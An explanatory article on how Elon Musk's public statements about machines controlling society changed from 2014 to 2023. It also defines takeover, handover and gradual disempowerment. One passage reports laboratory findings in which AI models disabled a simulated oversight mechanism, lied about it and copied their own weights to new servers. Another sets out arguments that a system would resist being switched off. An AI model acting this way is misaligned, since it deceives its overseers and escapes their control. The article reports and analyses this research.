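# Elon Musk's changing public statements on whether machines will control society, 2014 to 2026

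## What it means to say that machines will control society

Elon Musk, who runs the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, has talked publicly since 2014 about machines becoming cleverer than people and ending up in charge of them. In a Twitter post that Arena's *The Silicon Man* dates to 3 August 2014, he said he hoped humanity was "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". In October 2026 he wrote on the same network, now called X, that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader" (reproduced in Torres, 2026, *Would the Singularity Foment War?*).

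A boot loader is the small program that runs when someone switches a computer on. It loads the main system, passes control to it and then has nothing more to do. The comparison implies that people's part in history is to get machine intelligence started. Musk used the image in both posts, with dread in 2014 and approval in 2026. It is harder to tell how far the posts disagree about what will happen.

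### Musk's companies

Musk builds the technology he comments on. Digital Trends' *Elon Musk thinks we should insert ‘neural laces’ into our brains* recounts that he co-founded OpenAI, then a non-profit research company, in December 2015. OpenAI later made ChatGPT. The quotation site Quotewise lists him as a co-founder of Neuralink, which develops implants that connect brains to computers. In 2023 he founded xAI, a competitor to OpenAI whose chatbot is called Grok.

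xAI is no longer a separate company. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the draft prospectus for its sale of shares to the public, gives the order of events: xAI acquired X on 28 March 2025, and SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February 2026. Five months after that second deal the AI business took the name SpaceXAI, as Moon (2026) reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*. The chatbot, the social network on which Musk publishes his posts and the rockets therefore all belong to one listed corporation.

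He controls that corporation in the literal sense. SpaceX has a class of shares with ten votes each, and Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) put his share of the votes at 85.1% before the public sale. *Elon Musk’s dream to consolidate his business empire hit a wall* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he now owns about 45% of the company and still has more than 80% of the votes. He is also chief executive of Tesla, but he controls only about a fifth of it and needs other shareholders to agree to any large decision. On 7 December 2026, Tesla and SpaceX gave up merger talks because special board committees that did not include Musk could not agree on terms, including what each company was worth.

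### Superintelligence and the ways of losing control

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. SmarterX, an AI education firm, has a similar working definition, which is AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task. A program that beats every chess grandmaster but can do nothing else is therefore not superintelligent.

The word "superintelligence" describes a system's ability, regardless of who is in charge. If people can still stop and correct a superintelligent system, they have not lost control of it. A society could also lose control to systems well short of superintelligence if it came to depend on them for too much.

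Official definitions of loss of control mostly start from the single AI system. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of the evidence on AI risk for policymakers, defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it when it behaves in unwanted ways. It defines loss of control as a scenario in which one or more systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has a stricter definition, under which regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

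Musk is talking about control of society rather than of a single model, so loss of control here means that people can no longer direct, correct or switch off the AI systems that shape their society. A rogue program on a few servers would meet the European definition but fall well short of this one.

Machines could come to control society through a takeover, in which AI systems seize power against human wishes. This would require systems able to defeat attempts to stop them, and usually also a failure of alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their makers or humanity intend. AI 2027, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, includes this outcome. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarises the scenario as one in which superintelligent AI brings about either human extinction or an irreversible concentration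 of power. Researchers have seen small elements of such behaviour in laboratories. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes models that, when told to reach a goal "at all costs", disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false accounts of what they had done. In the same research, a model that had the opportunity copied to new servers what the experimenters had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

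In a handover, people willingly give decisions to AI and can no longer take them back, whereas they can revoke ordinary delegation. Suppose a government lets an AI system draw up its budget and finds the results better than before. Some years later, it writes the system's authority into the constitution and closes the ministry that could have checked the figures. Nobody can now take back control of the budget, although the system did not deceive or overpower anyone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) allows for a related case, in which people lose control because they deliberately release highly autonomous systems.

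People can disagree about whether a given plan amounts to a handover. In 2026 Kokotajlo's group published AI 2040: Plan A, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Torres, a hostile critic, describes the end of that plan as a willing transfer of all power to trustworthy machines. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* stresses the cautious decade before 2040, when the planners would work on alignment, spread the technology's power widely and keep the process reversible. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a reversible decade may still lead to an irreversible step.

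Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence in small steps, as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government. The term comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which argues that institutions serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and institutions depend on human work and thought, which gives them a reason to keep people reasonably content. According to the paper, deliberate steering would also weaken if institutions no longer depended on people. For example, a state funded by taxes on its citizens' labour needs them to be healthy, educated and willing to pay, but it would have little incentive to see that they are represented if its revenue came mainly from taxes on AI profits.

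Nobody in that scenario decides to give up control. A firm that insists on close human supervision of its AI loses business to a firm that does not, and the next firm then faces the same pressure. Kulveit and colleagues add that the process could look like success to the people living through it, with fast growth and even comfortable incomes, while they have less and less say over what the economy is for. In practice, this is hard to distinguish from a handover. A hospital that lets AI choose treatments has made a decision, but many such decisions, each of them sensible, can together produce an outcome that no one chose.

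Researchers often use a coarser division. The *International AI Safety Report* calls loss of control "active" when AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, and "passive" when people delegate important decisions and then stop overseeing them, because the systems are too fast or opaque to follow or because people trust them. Takeover is active, while handover and gradual disempowerment are mostly passive. The distinction affects how to read expert opinion, because the 2026 edition's section on loss of control deals with the active kind. The sceptics it describes argue that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour. Neither argument offers much reassurance about passive loss of control, since monitoring helps only if someone still wants to act on what it finds.

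A few people could also keep command of superintelligent systems and use them to rule everyone else. Most of humanity would lose its say, as in the other outcomes, but human beings would still be in control. Someone who fears this outcome most may want to spread AI widely, while someone who fears a takeover by machines may want fewer people to have it.

### Four questions

A sentence about machines running society can answer any of four questions, and most sentences answer only one or two of them.

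1. Will machines end up in control?
2. Would that be bad?
3. Can it be prevented?
4. What should be done?

The example of death shows why these four questions need separating. Most people think their own death is certain and that it will be terrible. They can accept that it will come without being glad of it, because "certain" answers the first and third questions and "terrible" answers the second. Neither belief answers the fourth. One person who holds both takes blood-pressure tablets and writes a will, while another gives money to research on ageing.

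Something can be impossible to prevent and still be open to influence. No one has found a way to stop ageing, for example, but exercise and medicine change how fast it happens and how badly. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), researchers in Kokotajlo's group take a similar view of superintelligence, holding that people cannot prevent it but can slow it down until the world is ready. They are campaigning for an international treaty, so their view is not fatalism. Their claim is about whether superintelligence will exist, which is a separate question from whether it will be in charge.

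The first and third questions are also separate. A government can be sure that people will die on its country's roads next year and just as sure that lower speed limits would save many of them. The claim that something cannot be prevented needs a stronger argument than the forecast that it will happen, because it covers everything people could do and not just what they will do. Whether something can be prevented also depends on who is trying to prevent it. The head of a company that stops work on superintelligence can truthfully say "I cannot prevent this", because its rivals can continue, even if governments acting together could prevent it.

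People disagree on the second question more than the phrase "loss of control" suggests. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that some experts take the possibility of human extinction seriously. It also notes that the consequences need not be catastrophic, and gives the example of computer viruses, which have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. A few people would welcome the change. The same report cites a founding figure of modern machine learning who argues that AI could displace humanity and that "we should not resist succession". That remark answers the second and fourth questions but leaves the third open, because advising people not to resist would make little sense if resistance were impossible.

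Musk's changing statements could reflect a change in his forecast or in his values. If he came to believe only that machine control is unstoppable, he revised his forecast and may still dislike the prospect as much as he did in 2014. New evidence about the speed of AI progress would not be enough to explain his coming to think machine control is good, because that would be a change in what he values.

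### Reading and dating the statements

Musk's remarks come from posts, prepared speeches and spoken interviews, which deserve different weight as evidence. A post preserves his exact words, but it is short, often a reply or a joke, and no one is there to ask what he meant. The October 2026 post replied to another user's remark that Musk "was calling it SI in 2014", so the exchange began with what to call the technology rather than the future of humanity. Such a post is good evidence of his attitude that day but much weaker evidence of a worked-out position.

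A surprising claim in a prepared speech is less likely to be a slip, because the speaker chose the words in advance. But speakers also change their emphasis to suit the audience, for example shareholders or legislators. Company filings are an extreme case, because the company is liable for misstatements and lawyers review every line. A prospectus is therefore reliable on who owns what, but a poor guide to what the company's chief executive believes about superintelligence.

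Musk has room to explain his reasons in interviews, and a good interviewer will press him on a vague answer, but his wording is looser. A percentage offered in conversation usually expresses a degree of worry, not a calculation, so a slightly different figure a year later means very little. A claim that Musk repeats over months and in more than one setting is better evidence of his views than a single vivid sentence.

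News reports also interpret Musk's statements. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) said he had "recast" his old warning in the October post. That may be right, but it is the reporter's inference, since Musk repeats the bootloader image in the post without mentioning the warning.

Dates also need care, because what matters is when Musk made a statement rather than when it was published. A post's time stamp gives this to within a day. Torres reproduces the 2026 post with a stamp of 12:37 a.m. on 5 October, when it was still 4 October a few time zones to the west. Interviews are harder to date because a broadcaster may hold a recording for months. An interview released after a post can therefore contain the older view, and anyone who orders the two by publication date will get the change of mind the wrong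 way round. Some producers prevent this by giving the recording date, as 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) does for a conversation with Kokotajlo on 27 and 28 July 2026. Without such a note, the broadcast date gives only the latest possible recording date, and the events that the speakers mention help to establish the earliest.

Old remarks also reappear in new contexts. The Oxford Martin School's *Tesla boss Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence development is 'summoning the demon'* presents Musk's August 2014 posts alongside remarks he made at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology later that year, so readers have to separate what he wrote from what he said. Quotewise prints his 2014 boot loader post directly above a biography that gives his wealth as of October 2025, and a reader could easily mistake the eleven-year-old worry for a current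 one.

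## 2014 to 2022: Warnings, then a plan to merge with machines

In June 2014, before he wrote about boot loaders, Musk told the business channel CNBC that he had invested in two AI companies, DeepMind and Vicarious. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk*, he was not seeking a return but liked to "keep an eye on what's going on" because he saw "potentially a dangerous outcome there". He mentioned *The Terminator*, in which an AI with control of nuclear weapons tries to wipe out humanity, and said that nobody in the film had expected it. The technology investor Roger McNamee told CNBC that such worries were irrelevant. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?*, he thought mass surveillance, warplanes that could not fly and unwinnable wars were more pressing, and that people might well ruin the planet before anyone got AI to work.

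### The posts of August 2014 and the MIT talk

On 3 August 2014 Musk published the two posts that made his view famous. Pasick's *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (2014) reproduces both. In one, Musk recommended *Superintelligence*, a new book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, and wrote, "We need to be super careful with AI. Potentially more dangerous than nukes." In the other, the boot loader post, he hoped that humanity was not just a boot loader, then added, "Unfortunately, that is increasingly probable."

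The words "hope" and "unfortunately" make this his earliest clear statement that he would regret machines superseding people. The earliest transcript in which he calls that outcome "terrible" seems to be from September 2018, where he also gives "great" as the other possibility.

The post is weak as a forecast. "Increasingly probable" indicates that the probability is rising but not how high it is, so the phrase would suit someone whose estimate had gone from 1% to 5% as well as someone whose estimate had passed 50%. The post also leaves open how people would lose their place, since the image fits a handover or gradual disempowerment as easily as a takeover. The comparison with nuclear weapons is about the size of the danger, not who would be in charge.

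Musk said more at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 24 October 2014, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk*. At the centenary of the university's aeronautics department, an audience member asked whether he planned to enter the field of AI himself. He did not answer that question, according to the transcript in The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to 'summoning the demon'*. He guessed that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat", meaning a threat to humanity's survival, and said he was more and more inclined to want regulatory oversight, "maybe at the national and international level". He then made a remark that was widely repeated: "With artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon."

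Musk then described the man in the stories who has a pentagram and holy water and is sure he can control the demon. "Doesn't work out," Musk said. The warning is about people who are overconfident in their means of control. Taken literally, it would also make oversight pointless, which Musk had just asked for. The remarks are consistent if he meant that the person summoning the demon is a poor judge of the risk and that someone else should be able to step in.

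Musk gave this answer to a stranger's question without preparation, but his concern predated it. CSER, a Cambridge University centre that studies existential risk, noted at the time that he had joined its advisory board several months earlier.

### What Musk took from Bostrom

Bostrom's book came out in July 2014. Its best-known comparison is with gorillas, which are stronger than people but depend on human decisions for their survival. Bostrom argues that humanity could end up in the same position with respect to machines. He reasons that a machine as good as its makers at designing AI could improve itself, and each improved version would be better at making the next improvement, so the last stretch to superintelligence might be quick. He also argues that high intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a very clever system need not care about people, and that almost any goal gives a system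 reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. If the first superintelligence has a carelessly chosen goal, people may not get a second chance. Bostrom calls the task of avoiding this the control problem and devotes much of the book to possible solutions. He considers the problem very hard but does not treat the outcome as settled.

Musk repeated much of this reasoning in an interview with the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, broadcast in March 2015. In StarTalk's *The Future of Humanity with Elon Musk*, he describes a system that reprograms itself around the clock on millions of computers, after which "that's all she wrote". He then discusses the system's utility function, the quantity it tries to maximise. Even a goal that sounds safe, such as human happiness, might lead a machine to conclude, he says, that it should kill all unhappy people and inject everyone else's brain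 with dopamine and serotonin. Bostrom gives a similar example, in which a system told to make people happy puts electrodes into the pleasure centres of their brains.

Bill Nye, the engineer and television presenter, was in Tyson's studio and was unimpressed. He said someone could unplug the machine. When the others objected that it would not let anyone do so, he pointed out that a power station needs people to run it and that, in effect, somebody is always "shoveling the coal". This was a good reply to the idea of a program taking over the world from inside a computer, since the program would still depend on human labour. It is a weaker reply to the idea of a system with robots or willing human helpers, and it assumes that somebody wants to unplug the machine.

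In the book, Bostrom doubts that connecting brains to computers would help much, because the limit is how fast the brain can make sense of information, not how fast information can reach it. Musk left this argument aside, and within two years he was proposing such a connection as humanity's best defence.

### The Future of Life Institute gift

On 15 January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a Boston non-profit, announced that Musk would give it $10 million for a worldwide research programme to keep AI beneficial. Many leading AI researchers had just signed an open letter calling for such work, and Musk cited their support as his reason for donating (Siegel, *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, 2015). According to CSER (2015), most of the money was for technical research and the rest for fields such as economics, law and ethics.

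Nearly 300 applicants competed for the first round. In July 2015 the institute chose 37 projects and planned to give them about $7 million, keeping another $4 million for whatever research looked most promising later. Kumar describes several of the projects in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (2015). Three teams studied how AI systems could learn what people want by watching what they do. Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute studied how to keep superintelligent systems aligned with human values, and Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University worked on systems that explain their decisions. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*, the grants included $136,000 for a study of human control over AI weapons and $1.5 million for a policy research centre run by Oxford and Cambridge.

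Musk funded about $6 million of that round. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 after its staff and advisers read the applications and decided that good ones would otherwise go unfunded. One of those advisers was Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic. Open Philanthropy considered this the first grant round expressly meant to bring mainstream academics into AI safety. It also noted that rather few projects involved deep learning, the method behind today's leading systems, possibly because the small budgets put off some of the best-known laboratories.

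The gift is better evidence than any post that Musk then believed prevention might be possible, because funding research on keeping superintelligent systems aligned makes sense only if the problem might have a solution. But the gift was small relative to his wealth and did not commit him to anything further.

### Why Musk helped to found OpenAI

Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk on 25 May 2015 with a different approach. He had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and wrote, "I think the answer is almost definitely not," according to the text in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. If AI was coming anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", with the technology belonging to the world through a non-profit. Musk's later lawsuit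 against OpenAI made many of these emails public. The Decoder's *A 2015 email from Sam Altman to Elon Musk* describes a further message in which Altman proposed a small elite team and a five-person leadership group that included both men, and Musk agreed to all of it.

Musk had his own reasons for wanting a rival to Google, which had bought DeepMind. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes his private complaint about DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy". His OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever recalled his concern that DeepMind's chief, Demis Hassabis, could use artificial general intelligence (AI with broad, human-level ability) to create a dictatorship. In these emails, Musk feared what a person could do with AI at least as much as he feared AI itself.

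The public announcement of 11 December 2015, reproduced in Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015), was milder. The founders wrote that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" and should be shared as widely as is safe. OpenAI would be a non-profit so that it could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. It would encourage its researchers to publish and share any patents it obtained. Musk and Altman were co-chairs, and the backers had committed $1 billion, of which they expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years.

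Three weeks before the announcement, Musk emailed Altman that the structure did not "seem optimal" and that an ordinary company with a parallel non-profit would probably be better. OpenAI published the email during its dispute with Musk and had good reason to choose lines that supported its case, though Musk did write the lines quoted here.

The plan was also hard to reconcile with the talk at MIT. Distributing AI widely addresses the danger of one company holding all the power, but it also lets more people try to summon the demon Musk had warned about. The founders dealt with the conflict by adding the word "safely" but did not explain who would decide what was safe.

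Altman argued in his email that nobody can stop the technology, so the right people should build it. Musk later made the same argument, but his support for the project does not prove that he already thought the technology was unstoppable in 2015. Less than two years after the launch, he was asking politicians to slow the whole industry down.

### The request to US governors and the critics

On 15 July 2017 Musk spoke to the National Governors Association in Rhode Island. Morris reported in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face'* (2017) that Musk called for swift and decisive government intervention. e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor's Interview* includes a transcript of his argument.

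Musk told Brian Sandoval, the governor of Nevada, that governments normally set up a regulatory agency only after bad things have happened, the public has protested and companies have resisted for many years. He thought society could accept this for cars, aircraft, drugs and food, because a faulty product harms some people but doesn't threaten civilisation. He saw AI as a risk to civilisation as a whole, so rules made after the damage would come "too late".

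His second argument was that competition forces companies to race to build AI. A company that has it will crush a competitor that does not, and shareholders will demand to know why development is not going faster. No company can stop on its own, but a regulator can tell all of them to pause until it is satisfied that continuing is safe. Kulveit and colleagues later put the same mechanism at the centre of gradual disempowerment, though Musk in 2017 believed a government could interrupt it. He added that he was against over-regulation, and he defended regulation by asking who would want to abolish the Federal Aviation Administration and trust aircraft makers not to cut corners.

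Doug Ducey, the governor of Arizona, asked what rules Musk had in mind beyond slowing down. Musk answered that a government should first learn what was going on. This was sensible, but it was a much smaller step than the pause he had just described, and it gave the governors no specific legislation to draft.

Critics had been disputing Musk's warnings for some time. Andrew Ng, a leading AI researcher then at the Chinese search company Baidu, said in 2015 that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. In January 2016, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that generally favours new technology, gave its annual Luddite Award to the "alarmists" who predicted an AI apocalypse. It feared that such talk would scare people away from useful research.

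The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 2014 that the alarmists confused real progress on narrow tasks with progress towards a machine that has intentions of its own. After the governors' meeting he added that many of those issuing warnings did not work in AI, and he asked which behaviour Musk wanted a regulation to change. Fortune (2017) reported that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, also criticised the speech. In a live broadcast in July 2017, Zuckerberg called doomsday scenarios negative and rather irresponsible, arguing that AI would make driving safer and diagnosis better. Musk replied on Twitter that he had talked to Zuckerberg about this and that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited.

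That was a put-down without an argument. Musk had already given a better reply when he told the governors that he had seen the most advanced systems and that they should worry people. That claim answers the charge of ignorance, although his listeners could not check it. In posts that Live Science's *Elon Musk Worries That AI Research Will Create an 'Immortal Dictator'* quotes, he also returned to aviation and argued that public risks require public oversight, and that abolishing the aviation agency would not make flying safer.

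Ng's comparison depended on superintelligence being very far away, so it has become less convincing as AI has improved. Brooks's question has held up better, because anyone who wants to regulate a danger before it appears has to say what companies must not do, and Musk had not done so.

### From pets to brain implants

While he was asking for regulation, Musk also began to argue that people would fall so far behind machines that they could at best hope for kindness. In the StarTalk interview he said people would be like a pet Labrador "if we're lucky". On 1 June 2016, at the Code Conference in California, he compared them to a house cat instead. He said that with any rate of progress in AI, "we will be left behind by a lot", and that this was the benign scenario, according to The Journal's *Tech billionaire believes robots will reduce us to the role of a* "house cat". He also said at the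 event that "not all AI futures are benign", as Leaf recalled in *Elon Musk Fears A.I* (2017).

In 2016, Musk disliked the idea of machine control even if it came with good treatment, which goes further than a fear of extinction. He called becoming a pet the lucky case, but South China Morning Post quotes him as saying that he did not "love the idea of being a house cat". A pet can be healthy, safe and fond of its owner, but it has no say in where the household lives or whether the owner gets another pet after it.

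The phrase "any rate of progress" makes the argument sound stronger than it is. Machines that keep improving at any steady rate will eventually overtake people, but the rate determines whether that takes ten years or a thousand, and progress can also level off. Musk had offered some evidence about the speed of progress in a talk at Stanford University on 7 October 2015. In Stanford eCorner's *Elon Musk's Vision for the Future [Entire Talk]* (2015), he proposes to measure whether AI is accelerating by watching whether one's own predictions move closer. Three years before the talk, he had thought self-driving cars were ten years away. A year later he thought they were five years away, and by the time of the talk, three or slightly less. On those figures, the expected date moved from 2022 to 2018 and then hardly moved. The method also measures the forecaster's expectations as much as the technology.

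To keep humans from becoming AI's house cats, Musk proposed what he called a neural lace, a layer of electronics that would connect the brain directly to computers. Building one became the purpose of Neuralink. He argues that anyone with a phone is already a cyborg, because people use their phones to remember, calculate and communicate. He regards the slow exchange of information between person and phone as the weak point.

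In February 2017, at the World Government Summit in Dubai, Musk said that a computer can handle a trillion bits per second and a person about 10. In ITPro's *Elon Musk*, he calls the problem "mostly about the bandwidth", the speed of the connection between the brain and its digital counterpart, "particularly output". People take in a lot through their eyes but send out little through their fingers. A 1,000-word text is about 48,000 bits in a simple encoding, which would take a person 80 minutes to send at 10 bits per second and a computer less than a ten-millionth of a second at a trillion. He thought a faster link might achieve a "symbiosis between human and machine intelligence" and "maybe" solve what Bostrom calls the control problem.

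Musk gave his fullest explanation of why a fast connection would give people control in a 2018 conversation with the podcast host Joe Rogan (transcript published by The Singju Post). He divided the mind into the limbic system, which he treated as the seat of primitive drives, and the cortex, which does the thinking. He argued that the cortex, though much smarter, spends most of its effort keeping the limbic system happy. AI could become a third layer that serves the other two in the same way, he said, as long as the link is fast enough that the AI does not in effect separate from the person. If billions of people had such a layer, the future would be "the sum of human will". This is close to OpenAI's founding wish for AI that extends individual human wills, but it adds a physical link to the brain.

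The analogy does offer an example of a cleverer system serving a simpler one, which any hopeful account of superintelligence needs. But the cortex and the limbic system evolved together, share a blood supply and die together, whereas a data centre can run with no person attached to it. Faster communication also would not make a person think faster, which was Bostrom's doubt. If a machine proposes a million plans a second, a person with a perfect connection can still judge only a few of them. The race that Musk had described to the governors would work against the implant too, because a company whose AI waits for a human brain would lose to one whose AI does not.

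### The immortal dictator

In Chris Paine's documentary *Do You Trust This Computer?*, released in April 2018, Musk said that a single company or small group that developed "godlike digital super-intelligence" could take over the world, according to Live Science. The same fear was behind the founding of OpenAI.

Musk's other claim was that an evil human dictator eventually dies, but an AI would not, and "then you'd have an immortal dictator, from which we could never escape". Human tyrannies have had to deal with succession, and many have collapsed over it. A regime whose ruler never died would avoid that problem, so a tyranny that might otherwise last for decades could last indefinitely.

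Musk said an AI would destroy humanity without a second thought if humanity happened to obstruct its goal, just as people who build a road over an anthill do so without hating ants. This is a nontechnical version of Bostrom's argument about carelessly chosen goals. Of all Musk's statements from these years, it comes closest to describing a takeover through failed alignment. Five months later, he sounded much less sure that the outcome would be bad.

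### The Joe Rogan interview, September 2018

Musk's conversation with Rogan went out live on 7 September 2018 and lasted two and a half hours. Fortune's *Weed, Flamethrowers, and AI* (2018) led with the whiskey and marijuana. That is a reason not to rely on any single remark, but Musk repeated the same few claims several times, and he first made them well before Rogan asked for the whiskey.

When Rogan asked whether AI was one of his main worries, Musk said it was, but less than before, "mostly due to taking more of a fatalistic attitude". Rogan suggested that he had stopped worrying because he had lost hope. "Pretty much," Musk answered, but he added that the outcome was "not necessarily bad", though it was "definitely going to be outside of human control". Musk, who in 2014 had called the boot loader outcome increasingly probable, now regarded the loss of control as certain.

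He attributed his fatalism to politics. He had spent years urging people to slow AI down and regulate it, and "this was futile". He had spoken to President Obama, to Congress and to the governors. Obama listened, he said, but no one seemed to realise where things were heading. He had suggested, as he had to Ducey, that a government committee gain insight before writing rules. He expected regulation to come late instead, as it had with seat belts, which he said the car industry resisted for more than a decade although the figures plainly showed that they saved lives. He thought a ten-year delay would be too long once the danger from AI became real.

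This supports a narrower conclusion than the one he drew. Musk had failed to persuade governments for four years, but that does not show that they were unable to act, or that a later government with more evidence would refuse. He partly conceded this when Rogan asked whether people were more inclined to listen now, answering, "Maybe they will. So far they haven't." TimesLIVE's *Don't blame the dagga* (2018) also quotes him as saying that nobody had listened, which was an exaggeration. Hundreds of researchers had applied for his grants, and OpenAI existed partly because of his warnings.

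He was undecided about whether the outcome would be good or bad, saying "It could be terrible and it could be great." He rejected Rogan's phrase "doomsday countdown" but accepted that things were going out of control. He compared the arrival of superintelligence to a black hole, because nobody outside can see what happens beyond the edge. He said AI would certainly become a weapon, and that the danger before more serious AI arrived would most likely be humans using it against each other.

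Musk also recalled his boot loader comparison from some years before, saying "it feels like we are the biological bootloader for AI". In 2014 he had used the words "hope" and "unfortunately" when making the comparison, but in 2018 he presented it as a plain description. He argued that people were building ever greater intelligence, so the non-human share of all intelligence was rising and people would eventually make up "a very small percentage". He would develop this argument in the 2020s. In the interview, he moved from people having a small share of intelligence to their lacking control without explaining why one should lead to the other.

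He advised merging with machines, saying "If you can't beat it, join it," and called this probably the best scenario for humanity. This does not fit easily with his certainty about losing control. If billions of people with implants determined the future through the sum of their wishes, then people, in altered form, would be in control. It is unclear from the conversation whether he meant that people without implants would have no say or did not really consider the merger likely.

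He also said he would "rather be optimistic and wrong than pessimistic and right", because pessimists are miserable. That is a choice about how to feel, so his later cheerfulness may not mean he had learned anything new about the danger.

### Axios and the rest of the period

Despite his fatalism, Musk complained in a November 2018 interview for "Axios on HBO" that people were behaving like children in a playground, more concerned with who had called whom what name than with whether AI would destroy humanity. "That's insane," he said, and he again spoke of an existential threat. Axios' *Elon Musk* also includes a harsher version of the pet comparison, in which humans are like displaced primates rather than house cats that someone has taken in. Musk said that when humans became much cleverer than other primates, they pushed the other primates into small habitats and zoos, and "that's one possible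 outcome for us".

Musk said Neuralink's long-term aim was symbiosis with AI, so that governments and large corporations would not have a monopoly on purely digital intelligence. The company had about 85 engineers and planned to implant a chip with many tiny wires in the skull. Musk expected this to take about a decade. The first uses would be medical, such as bypassing a severed spinal cord or restoring lost memory. He was as pessimistic about Washington as he had been when talking to Rogan, saying that regulation was slow and linear while the threat was exponential and would probably outpace it.

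If that is right, it also counts against his own remedy, which is slow in the same way as regulation. A medical device has to go through years of trials, and surgeons then have to implant it in one patient at a time. The first full version needs a decade, and reaching billions of people would take much longer.

On 2 August 2022 he posted that the ratio of digital to biological compute, meaning the computing capacity of machines relative to that of brains, "is growing fast. Worth tracking." DailyO quotes the post. He was restating the percentage argument from the Rogan interview as a ratio that could be charted, and he included no warning or proposal.

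### The four questions in 2014 and 2018

| Question | 2014 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Will machines end up in control? | Increasingly probable | Certain, he told Rogan |
| Would that be bad? | Yes: "unfortunately", and AI is probably the biggest existential threat | Could be terrible or great |
| Can it be prevented? | Apparently yes, with care and perhaps regulation | Probably not, because nobody acts in time |
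| What should be done? | Be very careful, consider national and international oversight | Merge with AI; regulation would still be right |

The first answer changed most clearly. The third changed with it, although the 2014 entry is partly inference. Musk did not say then that people could prevent machine control, but he asked for oversight and soon afterwards paid for research that would have been useless if they could not.

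The second answer is the hardest to interpret. "Not necessarily bad" falls well short of approval, and in the same year Musk also talked about anthills, immortal dictators and apes in cages. He had become less certain that machine control would be a disaster, but he had not said that he wanted it. On the fourth question, he added a new plan but kept the old one. In November 2018 he was still criticising Washington for its slowness, which suggests that he still wanted it to act.

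## 2023 and 2024: Asking for a pause while founding an AI company

On 9 March 2023 Musk registered a company named X.AI in Nevada, with himself as its only director. Later that month he signed an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. In April he told Fox News he was going to build a chatbot called TruthGPT. He launched the company as xAI in July, more than two months before the proposed pause would have ended.

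Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI* describes the state filing that gives the registration date. According to eNCA's *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company*, the filing surfaced only after the letter had come out. When the letter was published, readers therefore could not have learned from the filing that one of the best-known signatories had just set up a competitor to the laboratories he wanted to stop.

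### The open letter

The letter came from the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit to which Musk had promised $10 million in 2015. It called for a pause in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released earlier that month. The pause should be public and verifiable, the letter said, and governments should impose one if the laboratories did not quickly agree. During the pause, the laboratories should write shared safety rules for outside experts to audit.

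The signatories also asked whether humanity should risk "loss of control of our civilization". They wrote that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders" (quoted in Taylor, 2023, *Elon Musk says AI will create a future*). This also applied to Musk, who was among the most powerful unelected tech leaders in the world.

Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the pause would have allowed other AI research to continue and companies to keep selling systems they had already released. The institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The other signatories, including Musk, learned of it only when asked to sign, so its wording is weaker evidence of his views than his own posts are.

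Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories to the open letter on 29 March. They included Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and two heads of AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, so Musk was not the only signatory with a stake in the industry. Pranksters added some false names before the official release, and the Future of Life Institute then tightened its checks. The institute's *FLI Open Letters* gives a later total of 31,810.

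Some researchers cited in the letter rejected it. The letter warned that AI could flood the internet with propaganda, and one of those researchers, Shiri Dori-Hacohen, called it "pretty rich" for Musk to sign when misinformation had reportedly risen on Twitter since he bought it, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

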